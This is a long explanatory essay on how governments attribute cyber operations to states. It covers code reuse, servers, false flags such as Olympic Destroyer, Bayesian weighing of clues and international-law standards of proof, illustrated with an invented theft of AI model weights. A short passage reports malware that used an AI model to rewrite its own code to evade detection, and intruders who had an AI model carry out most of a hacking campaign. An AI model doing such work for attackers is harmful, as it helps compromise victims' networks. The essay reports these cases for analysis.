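# What evidence governments need before publicly blaming a state for a cyber operation

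## What public attribution is and what it claims

Public attribution is a government's official public statement that a named state is responsible for a cyber operation. A cyber operation uses code and networks to steal or alter information or to stop systems working. The US Justice Department made an early public attribution in May 2014, when it charged five Chinese military hackers with spying on American companies and a labour organisation. In the German think tank study *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, Rupp and Paulus (2023) found 164 attributions by four countries between that month and May 2023: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany (some through the European Union), 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan.

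Governments that are more often the accused now make public accusations too. China began doing so in 2020, and in June 2023 Russia's security service, the FSB, accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into thousands of Apple phones to spy on Russian diplomats. France held back from public attribution for years. On 13 May 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would systematically attribute hostile acts, according to the defence-affairs site War on the Rocks.

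States have no shared rule for public attribution. In 2015 the members of the United Nations agreed that a state facing a cyber incident should "consider all relevant information", including the wider context and the difficulty of attribution, but they did not specify how it should present its findings.

### Technical, legal and political attribution

People use "attribution" for several findings. Technical attribution links an intrusion to particular machines, tools and a known group of intruders. Analysts at a private security company can do this without taking a view on who employs the group. Legal attribution is the finding that the conduct counts as a state's own under the law of state responsibility, which has its own tests. Political attribution, as Rupp and Paulus use the term, means assigning an operation to a specific state. It becomes public attribution once a government body does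 this openly through an official channel.

That definition excludes anonymous officials' briefings to newspapers. It also excludes Scott Morrison's announcement, as Australia's prime minister, that a "sophisticated state-based cyber actor" was targeting the country, because he named no state. It does not cover private confrontation either, such as summoning the other state's ambassador, delivering a formal protest or expelling diplomats. The public record probably contains only a small part of what governments have concluded.

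*Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) defines public attribution more broadly, as the disclosure of information that ties malicious activity to a machine, to a specific perpetrator or to the adversary ultimately responsible. Under this definition, a government that published only the address of an attacking server would be making a public attribution. The three levels come from Herbert Lin, who wrote in 2016 that all of them involve some factual uncertainty, and that naming the party ultimately responsible also raises major legal and political questions. Accusing a rival state always means naming the party ultimately responsible, so the narrower definition is more useful here.

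Identifying the state behind a cyber operation and publicly blaming it are separate steps, taken by different people. In Germany, any of the ministries involved can start the process. The intelligence agencies and the national cybersecurity agency gather technical information while the Foreign Office consults allies. The Foreign Office then proposes whether and how to respond, and the ministries decide by consensus. A government can therefore be quite sure which state was responsible and still not name it, for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

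### The claims inside one accusation

Suppose that intruders spend five weeks inside the network of a company that trains AI models, and that several very large encrypted files leave the network over the last two nights. Four months later the company's government announces that Norland, an invented state, stole the company's best model. The announcement is one sentence long, but it contains at least four claims:

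1. Someone broke in, and the files that left contained the model.
2. The intruders were a group that security companies already know from earlier break-ins and call, say, Grey Heron.
3. Grey Heron works for Norland's military intelligence service.
4. The service, or the government above it, ordered the theft, or at least knew of it and let it go on.

Any of these can be false even if the ones before it are true. The files might have been test results. Another group might have used Grey Heron's tools, or planted them so that Norland would take the blame. Grey Heron might be a firm of contractors who sometimes work for the military and sometimes steal for private buyers.

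Uncertainty also compounds with each claim. If analysts think each claim is 90 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. Analysts do not always establish the claims one at a time, though. An agent inside Norland's military might report the order to steal the model, which would support all four claims at once but make them all depend on that agent's report.

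Of the four claims, the one about the state's role varies the most. Jason Healey, an American scholar of cyber conflict, set out a scale of ten degrees of state responsibility, which Egloff and Smeets reproduce. At one end, the government runs the operation with its own cyber forces and outside proxies working together. Further along are operations by government units acting outside its control, operations that the state orders outsiders to carry out, and operations that outsiders run with some state support or encouragement. Next are cases where the government knows of an intrusion and ignores it, and cases where it tries to stop the intrusion and fails. At the far end, the government will help to stop it. Egloff and Smeets argue that public attribution gets harder as the state's responsibility decreases, because the state has less control over the operation and can more easily deny involvement.

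A sentence such as "Norland is responsible" could cover most of that range, and governments differ in how much they narrow it. Rupp and Paulus found seven ways of naming the accused. The most specific is to name individuals who work for a state body. Less specific ways are to name the body itself, people acting for it or under its sponsorship, the government, or the country. The vaguest is to name only an "advanced persistent threat" (APT), the security industry's term for a skilled and typically state-run intrusion group.

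Officials sometimes make one claim themselves and cite others for another. In March 2023, German and South Korean agencies issued a joint warning about a group called Kimsuky. They wrote in a footnote that members of the IT security community regularly link the group to North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau, but did not themselves say that it worked for North Korea. US agencies similarly wrote in a 2022 advisory that industry reports tied three sets of intrusions to the FSB, while the US and British governments had formally attributed only one of them.

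Intelligence agencies attach confidence levels to their judgements to show how well the evidence supports them. The office that oversees the US intelligence agencies defined three levels in a 2018 guide, which Rupp and Paulus quote. High confidence meant that a finding was "beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative". Moderate confidence meant that the evidence was clear and convincing, with only circumstantial alternatives. Low confidence meant that most of the evidence pointed one way but significant gaps remained. Even high confidence is not certainty, and the security company Sophos warns in its *Confidence assessment* that such judgements "might be wrong".

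Confidence terms can apply to different claims in an attribution. In 2021 Japan's foreign ministry assessed it as "highly likely" that the Chinese government was behind a group known as APT40. That judgement concerns whom the group serves, and one could accept it while doubting that the group carried out a particular break-in. US agencies have also used these terms for narrower points, such as whether an operation was still under way. Most public attributions include no confidence level.

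### What there is to steal

In the invented case, the attackers steal a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large model has many billions of these numbers, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs are good enough. Almost all the cost of building the model goes into finding them. They are then stored in an ordinary file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission.

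Exfiltration means copying data out of a network without permission. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice the copying, and there is no missing data to prove it afterwards.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to someone else's model, collects the answers and trains a new model to produce similar ones. The developer can do this through the same interface that paying customers use, without breaking in or having access to the weights. The new model imitates the original's behaviour to some degree but has its own weights. Accusing a rival of distillation therefore requires different evidence from accusing it of stealing weights, even if its model looks suspiciously similar to the original in both cases.

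When model weights are stolen, a government might make a fifth claim, a possession claim, that Norland now holds a usable copy of the model. Showing that Norland's people broke in does not establish this, because the copy might be incomplete or encrypted with a key the intruders never found.

### The forms it takes

Governments publish attributions through several channels, and the channel affects what they say. A foreign ministry may issue a statement aimed at the accused state and the wider public. A cybersecurity agency may issue a technical advisory to show network owners what to look for and how to protect themselves. Advisories usually contain the most checkable detail, such as the addresses of servers the intruders used. That detail points to a group of intruders, but linking the group to a state takes intelligence and political analysis, which the agency may well withhold.

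Prosecutors can also bring an indictment (a formal criminal charge), and a finance ministry can place people or organisations on a sanctions list. Of the four countries that Rupp and Paulus studied, only the United States had used these channels to make an attribution. American law makes these attributions specific, because a prosecutor has to charge somebody in particular. The European Union can also sanction people and organisations over cyberattacks, but it deliberately does not treat this as blaming a government.

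Governments often combine these channels. The United States issued 32 per cent of its attributions through more than one channel at once, and since 2020 it has increasingly published a technical advisory alongside a political statement or an indictment.

Allies may join a public attribution. Rupp and Paulus classed 25 of the 164 cases as internationally coordinated to some degree. Some governments add their own assessment while others only express support, so the number of countries on a statement is not a count of separate investigations. When several allies blamed China in July 2021 for breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers, NATO as a body acknowledged the attributions by Canada, Britain and the United States and declared solidarity with the victims. Even a country's own assessment may rely on a partner's intelligence. Japan's 2017 statement blaming North Korea for WannaCry, a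 worldwide attack that locked victims' files and demanded payment, was based on classified American information, according to an unnamed official quoted in the Japanese press.

### Why governments do it

One purpose of public attribution is defence. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, explained in 2020 that network administrators have more flaws than they have time to fix, but act quickly when they hear that a state intelligence service is exploiting a particular one. The technical details matter most for this purpose, and a mistake about which ministry the intruders serve would do limited harm.

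Deterrence depends much more on naming the right state. There is little evidence that exposure, or the penalties that follow it, discourages governments from such operations. Egloff and Smeets cite Columbia University researchers who examined how public disclosures affected nine intrusion groups. The researchers concluded that the disclosures "unequivocally failed" if the aim was to deter similar behaviour. They did see the intrusion groups pause their operations, which suggests that exposure forces intruders to spend time and effort even when it does not deter their employers.

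Governments also attribute in order to set norms, since a rule means little if nobody points out when a state breaks it. Egloff and Smeets think espionage is a poor place to start setting norms, because most states engage in it and international law has few rules on it in peacetime. This is a problem for anyone hoping to establish a norm against stealing model weights, which looks a lot like espionage.

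Finally, an attribution can justify a response. Sanctions often build on one, and so may countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a wronged state may take against the state responsible. An error does the most damage here because the penalty falls on the wrong state. No outside body has to approve the finding beforehand. EU Cyber Direct's *Charting of national attribution policies* quotes a national position in which a state deciding how to respond "acts as its own judge of the facts".

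Public attribution can also serve less public-spirited motives. Egloff and Smeets point out that a prominent case can win an intelligence agency credibility and help it defend its budget. The accused state will look for such motives, and inconsistency makes them easier to allege. One essay in *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a joint American and Chinese collection, describes US attributions as inconsistent in timing, channel and language, and argues that this makes them look politically motivated or unfounded to the state accused.

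### How sure, and how much to show

Every case raises two easily confused questions. The first is how sure a government must be before it accuses another state (the standard of proof). The second is how much of its evidence it must make public (disclosure).

On 7 October 2016, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that the US intelligence agencies were "confident" that the Russian government was responsible for hacking the Democratic National Committee and publishing the stolen material. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, notes that they gave no evidence for the assessment. Readers could see how confident the agencies were but had nothing to help them judge whether that confidence was justified.

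A government may have good reasons to withhold its evidence. The best of it might be an intercepted message or an agent's report, and publishing either could expose intelligence sources and methods. Conversely, officials might release detailed technical evidence that outsiders can check, but that shows only which tools the intruders used, not who gave the order.

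## How evidence points to a state

The network address in a victim's records usually belongs to a hop point, so it rarely leads straight to the intruder. *Cyber Threats to Elections*, a US intelligence glossary from CTIIC, defines a hop point as a hacked or purchased machine that disguises where an attack came from. Investigators have to work back from that machine using other evidence, some of which is easy to fake or impossible for outsiders to check.

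### A judgement in layers

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) argues that attribution is a matter of degree and divides the work into three layers. On the tactical layer, technical analysts ask how the intruders got in and what they did. On the operational layer, analysts combine those findings with other intelligence and the political context to form competing hypotheses about the attacker. On the strategic layer, senior officials ask who was responsible and why, and look for weaknesses in the answers.

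Uncertainty tends to grow from one layer to the next. In the invented Norland case, investigators with a thousand more log files might establish how the stolen files left the network and still not know who ordered the theft. The work can also start at a higher layer, as when an agent warns the government before anyone notices the break-in.

Rid and Buchanan use "aperture" to mean the range of sources investigators can bring to a case, and they think it matters most on the upper layers. Their main example is Moonlight Maze, a set of intrusions into the US Defense Department, NASA and other bodies that came to light in 1998. Investigators started with traces on the hacked machines, then added intercepts and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment. This wider evidence let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian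 government with what Rid and Buchanan call a reasonable level of certainty.

Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. That is plausible, but they had no access to classified work and relied almost entirely on security companies' published reports. They also stress that the quality of an attribution depends on time and money. Governments spend more on investigating the most damaging incidents, and in a crisis political events may move faster than the investigation.

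### Code

Programmers reuse code to save effort, so the code in a new attack can link it to an old one. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) gives the example of Agent.BTZ, malware (malicious software) that intruders used against the US Defense Department in 2008. The Russian group Turla later reused significant parts of that code in its own malware, Snake. The FBI relied partly on similar matches when it blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures.

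Matching code is weak evidence of a common author if the code circulates widely, and stronger evidence if few people could have had it. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shared important parts with a spying program called Duqu. The security company Symantec concluded that Duqu's creators had Stuxnet's source code, the version that programmers write and edit. Nobody could copy that version from an infected machine, so the match is strong evidence of a common author. Even a rare match may identify only a supplier. The security company FireEye found suppliers, which it called "digital quartermasters", that provide the same software to several groups.

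Outsiders can check code evidence better than almost any other kind, because any competent laboratory can repeat the comparison if somebody publishes a sample. But criminal gangs also study what analysts publish about state intruders and copy the techniques in their own attacks, according to Jon DiMaggio, a threat researcher quoted in TechTarget's *Case study*.

### Servers and domains

Intruders need servers to send instructions to hacked machines and to receive stolen files, and they often reuse these servers and the domain names that point to them. What investigators can learn from a server depends on how the intruders got it. If they hijacked it, its owner may know nothing. If they rented it, the provider may hold registration details and logs. If they own it, it may lead investigators to their physical location. Outsiders can look up some registration records but usually cannot see a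 provider's logs.

A server's location is weak evidence of a government's involvement. After attacks overwhelmed Estonian websites in 2007, officials traced some of the traffic to Russian government addresses, but the Estonian defence minister conceded that this was not enough evidence of a government role (Eichensehr, 2020, *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*).

Registration details can occasionally lead to a person. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, investigated an intruder who used the name "cpyy". Registration data connected the name to a man called Chen Ping. An online photo album showed military hats and equipment in Chen's office, and Hartley matched the building to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Anyone could have retraced his steps while the pages stayed online. Rid and Buchanan found the case convincing,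 although they reported that FireEye and the Russian security company Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into online identities.

### Working habits

Working hours and language can help identify the state behind an operation. According to the 2014 US indictment of five Chinese officers, their malware contacted its servers for instructions during Shanghai business hours, and the operators switched off this contact at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. CrowdStrike attributed one campaign to Russia because its developers had built most of their software during Russian working hours. Kaspersky found Spanish computer settings and Spanish slang in a spying program called Careto, including words it thought a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use.

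Clues such as timestamps, language settings and working hours are easy to fake. An intruder can change a computer's clock or language in seconds, or work at night to match another country's office hours. Even genuine clues are imprecise. Shanghai, for example, shares its time zone with Taipei, Singapore and Perth. Outsiders can check the times and words inside a published malware sample, but not the victim's record of when the intruders were active.

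It is harder to fake how a group behaves over weeks inside a network, such as which machines it goes to first or how it hides its tracks. The 2018 US intelligence guide that defined the three confidence levels calls these habits tradecraft and ranks them as the most important indicator, because habits are harder to change than tools. Its other indicators are infrastructure, malware, the attacker's intent, and information from outside sources such as security companies and the press.

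The guide describes attribution as "difficult but not impossible", and credits almost all the successes to attackers' own security errors. Rid and Buchanan also found that "adversaries reliably make mistakes". But a count of successes leaves out the intruders who made no mistake and whom nobody identified. An apparent mistake can also be planted to mislead investigators.

### Choice of target

What intruders look for can suggest who sent them. Those who steal credit card numbers are usually criminals. The code used in one spying operation contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which would interest few criminals. A false pattern of targets is hard to keep up if it means breaking into many networks for nothing. Outsiders can judge the pattern if they know who the victims were, although many victims never come forward. But several states may want the same thing, as they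 surely would with the weights of a leading AI model, so the targets may not show which one was responsible.

The difficulty of an operation can further narrow the list of suspects. Stuxnet used four or five previously unknown software flaws, and its makers needed detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and probably some of the machines to test it on. Rid and Buchanan thought that few governments, and probably no other kind of organisation, could have done the testing.

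### What intelligence services can add

Code almost never directly supports the claim that a government was responsible for an operation, but an intercepted call or email between the people who ordered it can. An adversary can use a tapped line to mislead the listeners, but only after discovering the tap. A human source inside the other government may know who gave the order and why, but may also lie, exaggerate or secretly work for the other side.

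Access to the adversary's own network can be better still. Slides for DARPA's *Enhanced Attribution*, a Pentagon research programme, list "exquisite accesses" among the sources for identifying operators. In January 2018 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* and the television programme *Nieuwsuur* reported that Dutch intelligence officers had broken into the network of a Russian group known as Cozy Bear in 2014 and taken over a security camera in the corridor outside its office. They could follow the group's intrusions into American networks and compare the faces of people entering the office with those of known Russian spies. To fake such evidence, the Russians would have had to discover the access and stage activity for the Dutch to observe.

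Outsiders can check almost none of this, so the evidence that is easiest for the public to check is mostly the easiest to forge. The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, suggests that forgers may plant clues more to weaken public confidence in an attribution, and so the political will to respond, than to trick intelligence services, which have other sources.

### Putting the clues together

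A simple calculation shows how several weak clues can make a strong case, and how the case can collapse. Suppose analysts start with odds of 1 to 4 that Norland stole the model, which is a 20 per cent chance. Three reports then arrive:

- A security company says the code matches that of Grey Heron, the group that works for Norland's military intelligence.
- An allied intelligence agency also names Grey Heron.
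- So does a second security company.

For each report, the analysts estimate a likelihood ratio: how many times more likely they would be to receive it if Norland were responsible than if somebody else were. They settle on 5, 4 and 3. If the reports are independent, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, allows the analysts to multiply the starting odds by all three ratios:

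1/4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 15

The odds are now 15 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. "Independent" here means that, once we know who carried out the operation, reading one report does not help us predict the others.

Now suppose the allied agency had simply read the first company's report and agreed with it, and the second company had copied the name. There is then only one clue, the code match, and the analysts may count it only once:

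1/4 × 5 = 1.25

Odds of 1.25 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 56 per cent, only slightly better than even. The government could still truthfully announce that three organisations had named the same culprit.

Forgery lowers the ratios themselves. The code match might have a ratio of 5 because it would appear in half of all break-ins by Norland and a tenth of those by others. If rivals plant Grey Heron's code often enough to raise that tenth to a quarter, the ratio falls to 2. Even if the other two reports are fully independent, the odds that Norland was responsible then fall from 15:1 to 6:1, a probability of about 86 per cent.

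The starting probability matters too. If the analysts had begun at 5 per cent instead of 20, the same three independent reports would have brought them only to 76 per cent. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, argued that states are likely to have backed attacks in a much narrower set of conditions than most people assume. Prejudice can also distort the starting estimate. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who find that local Shia activists carried out an attack and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran ordered it.

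Nobody has reliable figures for most of these ratios. Rid and Buchanan doubt that any routine could calculate an attribution, and they warn that mathematical formalism can hide a lack of insight. Some companies do score their evidence. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework*, for example, weights clues differently on the assumption that attackers have planted some of them. Such scores can make analysts' reasoning more consistent, but they cannot correct a bad estimate of how often a clue misleads. The calculation is most useful for reminding analysts to ask where each clue came from.

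A percentage also doesn't show how good the underlying evidence is. US intelligence rules separate the likelihood of a judgement from the analysts' confidence in it, and Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* notes that analysts must not combine the two in one sentence.

### When agreement is an echo

TrendAI, which sells security services, admits that without a structured method it becomes too easy to rely on "whatever name another vendor already uses" for a group. Companies also define groups differently, so two of them may use the same name for different sets of intrusions.

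Governments that share intelligence tend to make accusations together. *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) found that coordinated attributions went along with traditional alliances and intelligence-sharing agreements, and gave the example of the Five Eyes, a partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An ally's agreement still has some value as evidence, because the ally may have its own intercepts or may have tested the shared evidence and found no fault in it.

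Past accusations can mislead analysts in the same way. In the data that Derian-Toth and colleagues used, attributions named China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in 75 per cent of state-sponsored operations. Analysts might reasonably use this record to set their starting odds, but the data came from English-language sources, and the United States made more of the accusations than any other country. If some of those accusations were wrong, relying on them would make the next accusation against the same country seem more likely to be right.

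### The forged clue in Olympic Destroyer

Attackers sometimes plant false flags, clues meant to make an operation look like someone else's work. In 2015 a group calling itself the "Cyber Caliphate" attacked the French television station TV5Monde and posted Islamic State propaganda, but investigators later attributed the attack to Russia.

A subtler forgery followed on 9 February 2018, when malware disrupted the organisers' wireless internet at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, and took down the website spectators needed to print their tickets. Within days, security companies found that the malware, which they named Olympic Destroyer, resembled tools used by North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

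The most striking clue pointed to North Korea, but it was forged. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program, known as the Rich header, which lists the tools that built it. Kaspersky found that the header in an Olympic Destroyer sample exactly matched one in an older program by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Kaspersky then found that the header listed tools from the 1990s, although the program contained code that only a much later version of those tools could have produced. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. Few people other than malware analysts look at Rich headers, so the forger presumably meant analysts to find it.

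This discovery turned the clue into evidence against North Korea's involvement, because its hackers would have had little reason to forge their own signature. It did not show who the forger was, but servers provided part of that answer. According to Andy Greenberg's 2019 account in *Wired*, FireEye analyst Michael Matonis searched for documents similar to an infected one linked to the attack, and traced the servers behind them to a domain name that intruders had used in 2016 against American state election systems. US officials had already linked those intrusions to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer, and Britain publicly blamed the GRU as well.

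Outsiders could check Kaspersky's finding that the header was forged because the company explained its reasoning and other laboratories had the program. The case is somewhat reassuring about technical evidence, since even a careful forger left a contradiction. But the contradiction was in a part of the program that investigators might ordinarily have accepted without checking.

### Turla and the Iranian servers

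Comparing code and servers can mislead investigators even if nobody forges evidence. In October 2019 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency reported that Turla had taken over an Iranian group's tools and servers. Turla had broken into the Iranians' control systems and copied information about their victims and methods. It also used the Iranians' access to reach victims of its own, and searched for their hidden entry points on machines in at least 35 countries.

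The code and servers were Iranian, so a victim who identified both correctly could easily have blamed Iran for a Russian break-in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had earlier described two of the same tools, Neuron and Nautilus, as belonging to the Russian group Turla, and only later concluded that they were very likely Iranian in origin.

The order of events helped to separate the two groups. On some machines, an IP address linked to the Iranian group had installed the malware, and Turla's servers had connected to that malware later. The agencies judged that the Iranian group almost certainly did not know about Turla's access. A single victim would have struggled to tell the groups apart, because doing so depended on recognising both groups' infrastructure across many networks.

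Turla may have wanted only the Iranians' access, with the confusion as a bonus. Either way, a match to a known group's tools and servers shows that somebody used them, but it doesn't show that the group itself did.

### What AI does to the clues

State hackers were making themselves less distinctive before AI could write much of their code. In PortSwigger's *Hacking groups are keen to “blend in with the noise”*, a former NSA official said they were turning to widely available tools, which left private companies less confident in attributing operations to China. In 2017 Dan Coats, then US director of national intelligence, warned that advances in AI might make attribution harder.

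AI-written code particularly threatens clues drawn from an author's habits. Analysts look for these habits in variable names, debugging messages and grammar, as *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes. If a language model writes the program, many of the habits are the model's. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that could tell which of five models had written a program about 95 per cent of the time. Anyone can use these models, though, so identifying one reveals little about the intruder. A model can also produce convincing slang in a language the intruder does not speak, which weakens clues like those in Careto.

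AI may make the difficulty of an attack less useful for narrowing the list of suspects than it was for Stuxnet. In November 2025 Google described PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that security software would not recognise it. The same month, Anthropic reported that intruders had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, mostly with freely available hacking tools, and warned that less experienced groups might now be able to mount similar operations.

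Anthropic attributed the AI-assisted operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence. Using AI does little to remove clues such as servers, targets and intercepted communications. It can also create a new clue, because the developer of a commercial model may have a record of the intruders' instructions. Outsiders normally cannot see that record, and Anthropic published no malware samples or server addresses that they could have used to test its conclusion.

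## How sure a government must be under international law

A government can link a break-in to a known group without knowing whether the group's conduct legally counts as a state's. International law has detailed rules on when it does, but hardly any on how sure a government must be before it publicly blames the state.

The rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which binds states because they follow it out of a sense of legal duty. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) applies the articles to hacking and records where its Chinese and European teams disagreed.

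### When conduct counts as a state's own

A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, which include its ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies. If Grey Heron, the group in the invented theft, is a unit of Norland's military intelligence, the theft is Norland's act even if nobody authorised it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military officer who uses official systems to disable another country's power grid without authorisation. The officer's state is still responsible, because otherwise any government could escape blame by disowning its staff. It is not responsible for an officer who breaks into a network purely for private gain. The victim's lawyers would therefore have to show only that Grey Heron belongs to the service and was acting in its official role, not that anyone above it ordered the theft.

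The same rule covers bodies that depend so completely on a state that they are in effect its organs. A separate article covers companies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that runs part of the national cyber defence.

The law presumes that all other private people and companies act for themselves. Their conduct becomes the state's only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In the simplest case, the state instructs hackers to carry out an operation and they do so. If they go beyond its instructions, the state is not responsible for the excess, although it would be if its own soldiers did the same. Direction means a continuing relationship in which the state leads the hackers without spelling out every step.

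Lawyers have argued most about how much control over a group makes a state responsible for its acts. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, required "effective control" of the specific operation. The state must be able to decide how the operation starts and proceeds, and when it ends. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups. A state meets that test if it supports the group, for example with money or training, and helps to plan its activities in general. The ICJ kept to its own test in 2007 because it thought looser ones would blur the line between private and state action, according to Opinio Juris' *Error 404* (2022).

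Some scholars want to apply the less strict "overall control" test to hackers, whose ties to governments are often informal. Chen and colleagues think it is too early to say that the law has changed, and they point out that many hacker groups are too loosely organised to meet that test anyway.

A state that only funds hackers, gives them tools, shelters them or tolerates them is not responsible for their operations under this rule, so the rule excludes much of Healey's ten-degree scale. Such a state may have broken a different obligation. The European team thinks a state must at least stop an ongoing wrongful operation that runs through its networks, but accusing a state of failing to do so is less serious than accusing it of the operation itself.

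### The hacking contractor

Contractors are the hardest case. In a 172-page affidavit from June 2018, for example, an FBI agent accused Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, of taking part in a series of attacks, including WannaCry and a 2016 operation that cost Bangladesh's central bank about $81 million. Park worked for Chosun Expo, a company the investigators described as a front for the North Korean government. In *Attribution of Cyber Operations*, Mikanagi and Mačák (2020) assumed that everything in the affidavit was true and asked whether the attacks would then be attributable to North Korea under international law.

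They went through the rules in turn:

- **State organ.** The affidavit's summary described Park as a government employee, which would have settled the matter. The rest of the document shows that the company employed him.
- **Governmental authority.** No published evidence showed that North Korean law had given the company any public powers.
- **Instructions.** The affidavit contained no order to carry out the attacks.
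- **Direction.** Employees whom the company sent to Dalian, in China, had to hand most of their pay to the government, and a North Korean political attaché monitored them. Mikanagi and Mačák thought this was suggestive but not enough.
- **Control.** North Korea restricts internet access so tightly that the FBI thought the government had probably approved the use of the accounts behind the attacks. Approving the use of accounts is still a long way from controlling an operation from start to finish.
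- **Adoption.** A state also becomes responsible if it accepts someone else's act as its own. North Korea praised the hackers who attacked Sony Pictures but denied any part in the attack.

Mikanagi and Mačák concluded that the public evidence did not directly meet any of the tests. But the FBI was building a case against an individual and had not concentrated on proving the government's role. Mikanagi and Mačák also thought a court might infer more from all the links together, especially if North Korea refused to cooperate.

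Governments' wording sometimes reflects this difficulty. On the same day in December 2017, a British minister said it was highly likely that "North Korean actors" were behind WannaCry, while a US official attributed it to North Korea. The US claim goes further and needs evidence about the relationship between the hackers and the state.

If Grey Heron turned out to be a firm of contractors, Norland's accusers would have the same problem, because a government that wants deniability can keep its dealings with such a firm just short of effective control and still receive the stolen files.

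### How the International Court of Justice has treated proof

Lawyers commonly distinguish four standards of proof. *Prima facie* evidence is enough to support a claim unless someone rebuts it. A preponderance of the evidence makes the claim more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence makes it much more likely than not. Proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves no rational doubt. The International Court of Justice has never specified which of these it uses, but it has generally required stronger proof for graver accusations.

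The *Corfu Channel* case (1949) arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain alleged, among other things, that Albania had connived in laying them. The court said that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" needed more certainty than Britain had provided. It still held Albania responsible on the narrower ground that it must have known about the minefield and had failed to warn passing ships.

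Britain had no direct proof of what Albania knew, because Albania controlled the area. The court therefore allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. This helps victims of hacking, because the accused state usually holds most of the evidence. But the court also refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they lay in its waters. By the same reasoning, an attack from a server in Norland would not by itself show that Norland's government knew of it.

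The case also bears on evidence that a government obtains by hacking. Britain had swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, and the court condemned the sweep but relied on the evidence it produced. Chen and colleagues disagree among themselves about how far this reasoning extends. The Chinese team thinks a state should not base a public attribution on unlawfully obtained evidence, while the European team thinks it may, although the state remains responsible for how it got the evidence. On the Chinese team's view, evidence from an operation like the Dutch one against Cozy Bear might be unusable if breaking into the group's network was unlawful.

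In *Nicaragua*, the United States stopped taking part before the court ruled on the merits, but the court still required "convincing evidence" of Nicaragua's claims. It found that extensive American support for the contra rebels did not make the rebels' abuses attributable to the United States. It also warned that numerous press reports may all derive from one source and then have no more value as evidence than that source. The same caution applies when security companies copy one another's attributions.

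*Oil Platforms* (2003) is the closest of these cases to a dispute over malware. In April 1988 an American frigate, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, hit a mine in the Persian Gulf. Four days later US forces attacked Iranian oil platforms, and the United States later claimed this was self-defence. It pointed out that Iran had been laying mines, and that the serial numbers on other mines moored in the area matched those of known Iranian mines. But Iraq was laying mines too. The court called the evidence about the mine that hit the frigate "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and rejected the claim of self-defence.

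Much like a code match, the serial numbers linked the weapons in the area to a known maker but did not tie that maker to this particular attack. Mikanagi and Mačák cite a separate opinion by Judge Rosalyn Higgins, who noted wide agreement that more serious accusations need more reliable evidence.

The International Court of Justice was strictest in *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), where it required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had occurred and that the killings were attributable to Serbia. It found that the massacre at Srebrenica was genocide, but did not find that Serbia had committed it. In border disputes, where neither side has to accuse the other of breaking the law, the court appears to accept whichever account is more probable.

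### Why a government making a statement is not in court

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and its standards of proof govern what the parties must show the judges. Other tribunals have their own standards. The Articles on State Responsibility deliberately do not cover evidence, and there is no general international law of evidence. Outside a court, each state assesses the facts for itself and is accountable for what it then does.

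A public statement alone has few legal consequences. The Chinese team in Chen and colleagues worries more about unsupported accusations, but even it accepts that a false accusation may not breach international law if no countermeasure or use of force follows. The accuser would mainly lose credibility.

Governments can also punish the accused state without proving anything. International lawyers use "retorsion" for acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats or, in many cases, imposing economic sanctions. Eichensehr (2021), in *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint*, points out that a state may take such measures against any other state, within its treaty and customary obligations, so it need not first identify a wrongdoer. A government could blame Norland on thin evidence and expel its ambassador without breaking international law.

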